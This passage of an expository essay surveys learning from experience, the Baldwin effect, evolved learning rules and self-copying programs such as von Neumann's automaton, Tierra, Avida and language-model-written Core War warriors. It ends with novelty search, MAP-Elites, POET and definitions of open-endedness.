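Language models, by contrast, learned first from human writing. Silver and Sutton argue that this source is running out, because developers have used, or will soon use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Existing text also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They propose agents that learn for months or years from a stream of their own actions and the results. Rewards would be "grounded", meaning they would measure real effects, such as exam results or the strength of a new material, because experts who rate proposals in advance cannot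 reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, is a good example of learning from experience. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to above 70. Similar training is now a standard stage in building leading language models. A program checks the model's answers against known results or runs its code on tests, and an algorithm such as GRPO then adjusts the model's weights.

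All these successes depend on a check that is quick, uses few resources and is rarely wrong. A person's health and the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere change slowly and for many reasons, so it is far harder to tell which action earned the reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They suggest a reward function that combines measured signals to suit a user's goal and changes with the user's feedback, which gives human judgment a large role again. The case for learning from experience is strong in mathematics and programming but remains conjectural for the health assistants and tutors they describe.

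### Is learning a kind of selection?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, of 1905, holds that animals repeat behaviour that succeeds and abandon behaviour that fails. For the simplest learners the likeness to natural selection is exact. Suppose a learner takes action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and gets a reward *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of that action by θ*r*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), where θ is a small step size, and lowers the others in proportion. The average change in *p*ᵢ is

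θ × *p*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the learner's average reward. With two equally likely actions, rewards of 1 and 0 and θ = 0.1, the better action gains 0.025 per trial on average. Biologists use the same formula, the replicator equation, for the share of a type with fitness *r*ᵢ in a population with mean fitness *r̄*.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell applied the idea to every gain in knowledge, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". He said this required a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving those selected. Variation was blind if the right trial was no more likely to come early than late, and if a new trial made no use of the direction in which the last one had missed. It did not have to be random, since a radar beam that sweeps the whole sky in order is also blind.

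In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1975) gave a reason to expect this pattern everywhere. A theory that explains intelligence by appealing to an intelligent part of the mind leaves that part unexplained. A full explanation has to end in processes that need no intelligence, and Darwin's theory shows how generating and testing without intelligence can produce good design. The testing can also happen inside the creature, before it acts.

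Dennett later described four kinds of creature as levels of a tower. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trying actions and keeping those that work. Popperian creatures test actions in their heads before trying them, and Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to learn what others have found out. Samuel's program resembled both a Skinnerian creature, because it adjusted itself by its results, and a Popperian one, because it tested moves before playing them.

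Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell preceded food. They can do this without trying anything out, so their learning doesn't require selection. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, learns this way, but the survey he relies on lists no trial-and-error learning in any worm. Godfrey-Smith admits that the two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart in experiments, because an animal can also learn that its own action predicts food. A language model's first training resembles the learning of Pavlov's dogs, since the model learns which words tend to follow others.

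Gradient descent is a harder case for Campbell and Dennett. The weight in the one-weight network described earlier moved from 1 to 1.8 because calculus gave the direction of the error. There was no population, and the program adopted 1.8 without testing it against other values. Campbell's definition excludes this use of past error. His answer to such cases was that a shortcut contains knowledge gained by earlier blind trials, and Dennett likewise claimed only that generating and testing lie at the bottom of every improvement. Mathematicians did try many ideas before they had calculus, and evolution did produce mathematicians, but that history doesn't describe how the network improves. The broad claim that all learning is selection is therefore either false of gradient descent or uninformative about it. Reinforcement learning of language models combines selection with gradient descent, since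 the model produces varied answers, rewards favour some of them, and a gradient determines how the weights change.

The methods also get very different amounts of information from a trial. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average is 0.47 bits if the model passes one time in ten, and 0.011 bits if it passes one time in a thousand. Picking the best of 30 candidates gives at most 4.9 bits for 30 evaluations. In ordinary text, a next word that the model gave a probability of 1/4 carries two bits, so a thousand such words carry 2,000 bits. The gradient adds no information, but it shows how each weight should change. These figures support Turing's remark that rewards give a pupil very little information, and they help to explain why developers train models on text before they use rewards.

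### How learning can guide evolution

What a creature learns is normally lost when it dies, but learning can still affect evolution. James Mark Baldwin and others proposed this in 1896. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney separates two parts of the Baldwin effect. First, learning can make an incomplete instinct useful, so that natural selection favours it. Second, because learning takes time and involves mistakes, a complete instinct may gradually replace learning if the environment stays the same.

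Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea on a problem with no partial credit. Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 genes that set the connections of a small neural network, and only one of the 2^20 possible settings (about a million) was any use. A gene could be 1 (correct), 0 (wrong) or ? (undecided), with starting probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Each individual made up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections and stopped if it found the right setting. If that took *i* guesses, its fitness was

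1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*)/1,000

An individual that failed had a fitness of 1, and one with all 20 genes correct had a fitness of 20. Fitter individuals mated more often, and their children inherited the original genes, including the question marks.

Any individual with a 0 was bound to fail. For the rest, the chance of success depended on how much they had to guess:

| Undecided genes, with all others correct | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
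|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.5% |
| 13 | 11% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | almost 100% |

Learning therefore surrounded the single solution with a slope that selection could climb. Houghton says learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. About three individuals in the first generation have no 0, and the expected number that learn the solution is about 0.56, so an individual that learns it usually appears within a few generations. Without learning, and with ones and zeros equally likely, the expected number of correct individuals is about 0.001.

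In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the wrong genes soon disappeared. After 50 generations, about 55 per cent of the genes were correct and 45 per cent were still undecided. Selection does little to remove the last few undecided genes, because an individual with five of them needs only about 32 guesses and has a fitness of about 19.4. Inman Harvey continued the simulation for 500 generations, and the undecided genes became rarer but never vanished. Turney attributes their persistence to random mutation.

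The comparison overstates the benefit of learning, though, because it counts individuals and ignores their guesses. Turney points out that 1,000 individuals over 50 generations give evolution without learning only 50,000 trials. With learning, the same population can make up to 50 million guesses, enough to hit the solution about 48 times by blind guessing. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a learning trial can help almost as much as a whole new organism, and for an animal it takes far fewer resources. But on a computer, checking a guess may take as long as evaluating a new candidate. Learning then helps only by creating a slope that guides the population after its first success.

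Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and they argued that mating would break up a correct individual's combination of genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, show that this argument is wrong. When a correct individual mates with a random one, about one child in 19 is correct. A correct individual's fitness of 20 allows about 20 matings, which yield slightly more than one correct child, so the solution can spread. Learning helped, but the solution still took over the whole population in 14 of 100 runs without it. These runs started with half of the genes correct, and *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) suggests that evolution without learning has a reasonable chance only if that share is above about 0.4.

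### Inheriting what a parent has learned

In the Baldwin effect, parents do not pass on what they learn, although the effect can look like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, an idea associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In the simulation, a parent that has found the right settings still passes on its question marks, so each child has to guess again. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the program would write what the parent learned into the parent's genes, and a parent that had learned everything would pass on a complete solution.

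Software can inherit learned traits whenever the genotype and the learned result have the same form. A trained network's weights are a list of numbers, and copying them copies whatever the network has learned. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses this kind of copying. The program trains many networks side by side and from time to time replaces a poor performer's weights and training settings with those of a better one. It then changes the copied settings slightly and resumes training. Selection therefore acts on networks that gradient descent has already improved, and the copies don't have to relearn what those networks learned.

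Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that Lamarckian inheritance can be difficult even for a computer. If the genotype is a set of instructions for growing a network, the program would have to work out which change in the instructions would have produced the learned connections, and there may be no practical way to do so. Lamarckian inheritance also makes it harder to adapt when conditions change, because a child that inherits only fixed settings has to wait for a mutation, whereas undecided genes would let it learn a new solution.

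### Evolving the learner

Turney applies this trade-off to the design of learning programs. He defines "bias" as everything, other than the data, that determines what a program learns. A strong bias narrows the search, which saves time if the bias is correct but misleads the program if it is wrong. He concludes that a program that adjusts its own bias should start with a weak one and strengthen it gradually. Evolution can adjust bias by changing the learner's structure or its learning rule.

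In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen presented NEAT, a method that evolves the wiring of neural networks. It starts with very simple networks, and mutations add connections and units. Every new connection gets a serial number, so recombination can match up corresponding parts of two networks with different shapes. Networks compete mainly with similar ones, which gives a new structure time to improve before it has to compete with the best in the population. In its basic form NEAT also evolves the weights, so the individual networks do not learn.

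AutoML-Zero, by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google (2020), evolved the learning procedure itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and updated the memory after seeing the correct answer. The parts started empty, and mutations added, removed or changed basic mathematical operations. The fitness function scored how well each program predicted new examples after training. Evolution rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which the researchers had not supplied, and later added known refinements, such as averaging the weights over time. The researchers had chosen the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks.

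In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues used evolutionary search to find reinforcement-learning algorithms. Starting from scratch on simple control problems, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning. In 2023, another Google team used evolution to find Lion, a rule for training large networks that needs less memory than the usual one because it keeps only one running average per weight.

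The strongest discovered rule so far came from a different kind of search. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Silver, reported it in *Nature* in October 2025. One neural network served as the learning rule, determining how a population of game-playing agents changed with experience. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust this network so that the agents it trained played better. After training on 57 Atari video games, the rule did better on them than rules designed by people, including that of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. It also beat published methods on a set of games not used to discover it. The rule had come to use the agents' later predictions as targets for their earlier ones, which is the principle behind Samuel's delta.

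## Programs that copy themselves

In the evolutionary algorithms described so far, an outside program copies the candidates. A self-reproducing program makes the copy with its own instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains that the programmer of an outside copier also fixes the rule for which candidates get copied, whereas in self-copying programs anything that helps them copy themselves counts as fitness, and the copying method can itself mutate. The difference is partly one of degree, because even a self-copying program needs a processor to run it and memory to hold the copies.

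A very small example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. This one is in the language Python:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The last command prints the template, replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of it and the doubled percent sign with a single one. The program uses the same text twice, as a pattern to follow and as material to copy. But a quine doesn't reproduce without help, because somebody has to save its output and run it.

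### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the same double use for a machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He started from a puzzle. Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some lineages have become far more complicated. But a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to build it, so it should always be more complicated than its product.

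Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among a large supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and devices that join or cut. It contains a constructor A, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier B, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller C. The machine also carries a description of all three, written φ(A + B + C), in the form of a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. To reproduce, it goes through these steps:

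1. C switches on B, which makes a second copy of the description.
2. C switches on A, which follows the description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches the spare copy of the description to the new machine and releases it.

There are now two complete machines, each with its own description. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, and B copies it without interpreting it. If the description had to include a description of itself, that one would have to include another, and so on forever. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies the combination of copying and interpreting as the key to avoiding this paradox. Von Neumann preferred copying a description to copying the machine directly because the description is a chain with a beginning and an end, while a machine's parts connect in all directions and are hard to keep track of.

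The design also allows evolution. A random change to A, B or C in the finished machine will usually stop it from reproducing. A change to the description, however, appears in the offspring, which also receive B's copy of the altered description. If the change affects the passage on A, B or C, the offspring will usually be sterile. But the description can also include a device D that plays no part in reproduction, and a change to that passage gives the offspring a modified D that they can pass on. Von Neumann thought a definition of self-reproduction should require heritable mutation of this kind, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

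He also guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could build others at least as complicated as itself. Copying alone takes far fewer parts. Christopher Langton showed that a pattern can reproduce itself without being able to build other machines (Pesavento, 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*).

Cells turned out to use the same logic. Enzymes copy DNA whatever it codes for, as B copies the description. Like A, ribosomes build by following instructions, which are transcribed from the DNA, and the proteins they build include the copying enzymes. Chromosomes thus contain only a description of the means of carrying out an organism's plan, as in von Neumann's scheme, which he had worked out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner contrasted von Neumann with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had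 suggested in 1944 that chromosomes contain both the plan and the means.

### Copying a machine by its behaviour

Wiener's scheme, described earlier, needs no description of the machine's parts. Its noise test gives the right dial settings because the square of each standard component's output averages 1 and the product of two different components' outputs averages 0. Suppose an unknown device behaves like three times component 1 plus twice component 2. Multiplying its output by that of component 1 and averaging over time gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, the correct dial setting for component 1.

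The first copy matches the original only in behaviour, but later copies match the first copy in structure as well. The scheme can't pass on a feature that has no effect on behaviour, whereas von Neumann's copier duplicates every part of the description. The scheme also needs measuring equipment and a blank set of components outside the device, so the device contributes less to its own reproduction than von Neumann's machine does.

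### Tierra

Self-copying programs became popular in 1984 with Core War, a game in which players' programs fight inside a simulated computer. According to *Tierra*, a set of class notes from Stanford, the game introduced the ecologist Ray to self-copying code. He thought Core War programs and computer viruses were unlikely to evolve because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks it.

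Ray therefore designed a simulated computer, Tierra, with a more tolerant language. It has 32 instructions, while Core War's language has about 10^11 by his count, which includes the numbers that each instruction carries. Tierra's programs also avoid numerical addresses. A jump instruction comes with a short pattern, such as 0001, and the processor moves to the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, much as molecules in a cell find each other by shape. The code still works if it ends up somewhere else in memory.

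Each program has its own processor, and the processors take turns. The memory, which Ray called the soup, usually had room for 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to its own block of memory, but it can run other programs' code. When the soup fills up, the system removes programs, mostly old ones and those that cause errors. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, obtains a free block of the same size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy as a new program. Mutations come from occasional errors in copying and in the memory.

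The ancestor's code is its only description of itself. The processor runs the code as instructions, and the ancestor's copying loop reads it as data. Ray compared it to RNA, which can store genetic information and also do chemical work.

Shorter programs have less to copy, so mutants that lost instructions but could still reproduce tended to spread. Some lost the copying code altogether, including one with only 45 instructions. When it tried to copy itself, its pattern search found a neighbour's copying code, and its processor ran that instead. Such a parasite reproduces quickly but needs hosts nearby. As parasites multiply, they crowd out their hosts, and many then fail to find one, so the two populations rise and fall like those of predators and prey.

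Some hosts then became immune. A parasite's processor has to keep a record of the parasite's size and location while it runs a host's code. According to a page in the Ars Electronica festival's archive, the code of immune hosts does not keep this record. The hosts therefore have to examine themselves again before every copy, which takes processor time. In some runs, parasites overcame this defence by re-examining themselves as well.

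Ray (1995) also describes a "hyper-parasite" that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's size and location with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Later programs could reproduce only in groups whose members passed control of their processors to one another. Cheats then appeared that kept control of any processor they received.

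Ray had not planned the parasites or the defences, although he had made them possible by letting programs run one another's code. The arms race came from selection that nobody had specified in a fitness function. But selection for fast copying favoured small programs, and the shortest one that could reproduce without a host had 22 instructions.

### Avida and the EQU experiment

In Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began in 1993, each program has a private memory and a place on a grid, and it gets extra processor time for performing calculations. The programs still copy themselves, but people choose which calculations to reward, so Avida lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

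Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used it for *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They wanted to know whether evolution could produce a function that works only if many instructions cooperate. Their hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the bits are equal. The language had a single logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Computing EQU for two bits *a* and *b* takes five of these operations:

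*n* = NAND(*a*, *b*)
*p* = NAND(*a*, *n*)
*q* = NAND(*b*, *n*)
*x* = NAND(*p*, *q*)
EQU = NAND(*x*, *x*)

If both bits are 1, for example, *n* is 0, *p* and *q* are 1, *x* is 0 and the answer is 1. A program must also read the numbers, move intermediate results around and output the answer. The shortest program the researchers knew of that did all this had 19 instructions.

They also rewarded eight simpler functions, doubling the reward for each additional NAND operation a function required. Performing NAND multiplied a program's processing speed by 2, XOR (the value *x* above, which is 1 where the bits differ) by 16, and EQU by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations with these rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. If rewarding the simpler functions made no difference, the chance of all 23 successes falling in the group with those rewards would be about four in a billion.

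EQU evolved by building on the simpler functions. Once a program could perform one of them, selection spread it through the population, so the next useful mutation could occur in any of thousands of copies. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the ancestor by many. No particular simpler function was essential, and some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they first appeared.

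The failure of EQU to evolve in any of the 50 populations without stepping stones is not conclusive evidence that they are necessary, since that result would still be fairly likely if EQU evolved a few per cent of the time. The researchers had also supplied convenient stepping stones, since XOR is a single NAND operation away from EQU. Their experiment is strong evidence that random mutation and selection can build a complex function if simpler versions or parts of it are already useful. It does not show whether an environment would provide such stepping stones if nobody had designed them.

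### Self-copying programs from random code

Both Tierra and Avida start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. John Koza found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) later let random programs modify one another to see whether a self-copying program would arise.

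Their main experiment used 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move a reading or writing position, change a byte by 1, copy a byte or form a loop. In each round, or epoch, the system joins random pairs of strings end to end, runs each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and separates them again. Because code and data share a string, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system has no fitness function, and the number of strings never changes.

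If a string S can copy itself over any partner F, their meeting produces two copies of S (S + F → 2S), and the copies multiply rapidly. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup. Thousands of copies of one string compress well because a compressor can store the string once and refer back to it, while random bytes hardly compress.

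To find out where the copiers came from, the researchers ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and copiers took over in three. When they added a handwritten copier at the start, it took over in 22 per cent of runs, so working copiers were evidently rare among the initial strings. Copiers still took over in about half of the full-length runs without random mutation. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

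Whether copiers appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. No copier appeared in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can express any computation. The shortest copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. If only one 25-byte sequence worked, the chance of hitting it at random would be about one in 10^60.

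Members of the same Google team later revised part of the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests whether a program's copies can still copy themselves after five generations. This let them count copiers when they first appeared, even if they never spread. On a slightly different version of the main language, they compared interaction with simply generating random strings:

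| Method | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, byte frequencies measured in a soup shortly before takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart. Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-tuned random mutation finds copiers at least as easily as interaction does. That result depends on the tuning. Generating a whole new string changes far more bytes than a typical interaction, so they also tried mutating between one byte in 50 and one in 200, which is closer to the rate in the soup. At these rates, finding a copier took 200 to 950 million programs with all values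 equally likely and 10 to 35 million with the frequencies measured in the soup, both slower than interaction. The mixture that included 64 needed only 0.5 to 1.9 million, but people who understood the language had chosen that mixture.

The next stage requires interaction, because a copier can spread only by overwriting other programs. The team also blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces into more complex strings. Copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The first copier therefore seems to arise more by luck than by a gradual build-up of parts, and sustained natural selection begins only once it exists.

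### Core War with a language model

Competition might make self-copying programs more capable over time. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied such competition in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and try to make each other crash. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some search for opponents, and some copy themselves to many places. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. An outside program ran the battles and decided which warriors to keep, so this is an evolutionary algorithm even though some warriors copy themselves during a battle.

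At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness, so if one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average, which suggests that each was overfitted to its own opponent. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat 1.7 per cent on average.

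The researchers then ran the process in rounds, with each new warrior competing against the champions of earlier rounds. They named the method after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Over 96 runs, the warriors got better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, and one beat about 80 per cent of these opponents. Pitting each new warrior against more of the earlier champions also led to 77 per cent fewer circular contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

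Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different animals evolving eyes independently. The tendency was weak and showed up only when they pooled many runs. It still suggests that a contest with fixed rules leads towards a good all-purpose strategy, with little sign that new strategies would keep appearing indefinitely.

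### Why these worlds level off

Ray hoped to start a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. His programs did evolve in the full Darwinian sense. But the programs in all these worlds have achieved only narrow things. They copy themselves efficiently, exploit their neighbours, compare two numbers or win at one game. None learned from events during its lifetime, as even a nematode worm does. Researchers disagree about what these worlds lack.

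Ray was concerned about brittle code. He cited Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin's suggestion that making self-copying patterns more robust is probably the central problem of artificial life. Brittleness certainly slows evolution, but it can't be the whole explanation. Tierra's language tolerated mutation well enough for a long arms race, and the warriors in Core War converged even though a language model proposed the changes.

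Another explanation is that these worlds reward too few abilities. Extra code in Tierra slows down copying, so it is an advantage only if it helps a program exploit others or defend itself. The EQU experiment supports this view, because complex functions evolved when the researchers rewarded the steps towards them. The list of rewards ended with EQU, and if people must keep extending it, much of the invention comes from them. Ray's parasites and hosts created new problems for one another without such a list, but it is unclear why they did not go on to create harder ones.

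The programs may also lack some of the mechanisms that help organisms evolve. Knierim and colleagues believe that organisms gain a great deal from recombining genes and acquiring them from other species, and that nobody has yet found a good equivalent for programs like theirs. But recombination is unlikely to be enough, since genetic algorithms have used it for decades and still stall. Most self-copying programs also lack von Neumann's separate description, so a mutation in the working code can damage the copier directly.

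Finally, the experiments may be too small or too short. Tierra's soup had room for 750 copies of the ancestor, whereas a litre of seawater typically contains around a billion bacteria, and life had existed for roughly three billion years before the Cambrian explosion. If so, bigger soups and longer runs would keep producing more complex programs. If the environment is the obstacle instead, a bigger soup would reach the same plateau sooner and stay there.

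## Evolution without a fixed goal

The self-copying programs had no goal beyond reproduction. Evolutionary algorithms that do have a goal can stall when their fitness function is deceptive, meaning that following it uphill leads to a dead end. One of the bit-string problems described earlier was deceptive by design, because the score rewarded zeros although the best string was all ones. Practical problems are often deceptive without anyone intending it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares them to a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull and loosens only when you push your fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

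### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley tested a search that ignores the goal. A simulated robot had to reach a point in a maze within a fixed time. It could sense the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved the neural network that steered it. In some runs, a robot's fitness depended on how close to the goal it finished. Robots that ended in dead ends near the goal therefore scored higher than robots that had started on the correct route but were still far away.

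In other runs, selection favoured robots that finished where few had finished before. The novelty of a robot *x* was its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

The neighbours came from the current population and from an archive of robots that had been unusually novel when they appeared. A robot's score was the average squared distance between its finishing position and those of its neighbours. With three neighbours (*k* = 3), a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from them scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while one that stops 5, 6 and 7 units away scores about 37. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

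| Selection for | Easier maze | Harder maze | Harder maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finishing positions | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search succeeded because robots had soon explored the dead ends, and the only new places left were further along the route. When two outer walls were removed, a robot could always find a new place by wandering into the open, so rewarding novelty no longer led robots through the maze.

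The walls therefore provided much of the guidance, as did the decision to compare finishing positions. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, which treats all places equally far from it as identical, 11 of 40 runs solved the harder maze. But recording each robot's position 200 times during its run made no significant difference. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance. It removes the need to know the route to a solution, but someone still has to decide which differences in behaviour matter.

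### MAP-Elites

Novelty search doesn't try to improve a behaviour once it has found it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm that looks for variety and quality together. For robots, MAP-Elites works like this:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of robot types.
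2. The program generates random robots, tests them and keeps the fastest in each cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the robot there.
4. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its features. The copy moves in if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the occupant. The program then returns to step 3.

Suppose the random robots have these speeds:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
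|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | empty | 2 |
| Heavy | 3 | 5 | empty |

The program happens to pick the light, tall robot, the slowest of the four. Its child is light and of medium height, with a speed of 3, and fills an empty cell. Later the program picks this child and produces a heavy robot of medium height with a speed of 6, which replaces the one with a speed of 5. Another child is heavy and short with a speed of 2, and the program discards it because the robot already in that cell is faster.

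| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heavy | 3 | 6 | empty |

The fastest robot is now descended from the slowest, which an algorithm that kept only the top three would have discarded. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching them separately. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also keeps an archive of past variants as possible parents.

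Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many fitness evaluations. The grid also grows quickly with the number of features, since ten features with ten ranges each would give ten billion cells. Because the user fixes the grid in advance, the algorithm can run out of new types to find.

### POET: evolving the problems too

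In nature, organisms create new problems for one another. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents problems while it solves them. Its problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a neural network. Starting from flat ground, POET repeats three operations:

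- It mutates courses on which the walker already does well, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
- It trains each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
- It tests walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

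In one POET run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET placed a copy of it on a course with stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat course, where further training brought it to a score of 349. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. A walker needed 230 points to pass. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points if they fell. Training on a series of steadily harder courses also failed on most of the more difficult courses. When the researchers switched off transfers between courses,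 POET itself solved no courses in the hardest class.

These results are good evidence that detours can help, but the comparisons favour POET in two ways. The test courses were ones POET had already solved, and nobody can tell POET to solve a particular course. In the comparison with steadily harder courses, the training budget also covered only the line of ancestors that led to POET's solution, not its work on other branches. Saying that a course "could not be solved by direct training" therefore means only that particular methods failed on it within a particular budget.

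### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed goal or an end. No finite experiment can prove that a process will never end, so researchers look for signs that it is still going. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and others proposed "evolutionary activity" statistics. Researchers using them give each component of a system, such as a gene or a species, a counter that rises while it survives. They then compare the counts with those from a copy of the system where selection is random. If new components keep appearing that last longer than chance would explain, the system is still producing adaptations. According to Lehman and Stanley, an artificial world called Geb passed a test of this kind but did not appear to approach nature's diversity or complexity.

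Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer sees a series of products, which could be organisms, designs or scientific papers, and learns from them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

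- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

An error of *T* − *t* satisfies both conditions. After five products, the error is 5 for the tenth and 15 for the twentieth; after eight products, the error for the tenth falls to 2. But the novelty condition doesn't require the error to grow without limit. An error of 1 − 1/(*T* − *t*) also satisfies both conditions, although it never reaches 1. A system can therefore count as open-ended even if the error rises by less with each later product.

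Random noise fails because an observer of a screen of random dots soon learns how likely each dot is, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the screen to unrelated patterns, the surprises continue, but earlier patterns don't help predict later ones. Noise also fails by the activity statistics, because no pattern lasts longer than it would by chance.

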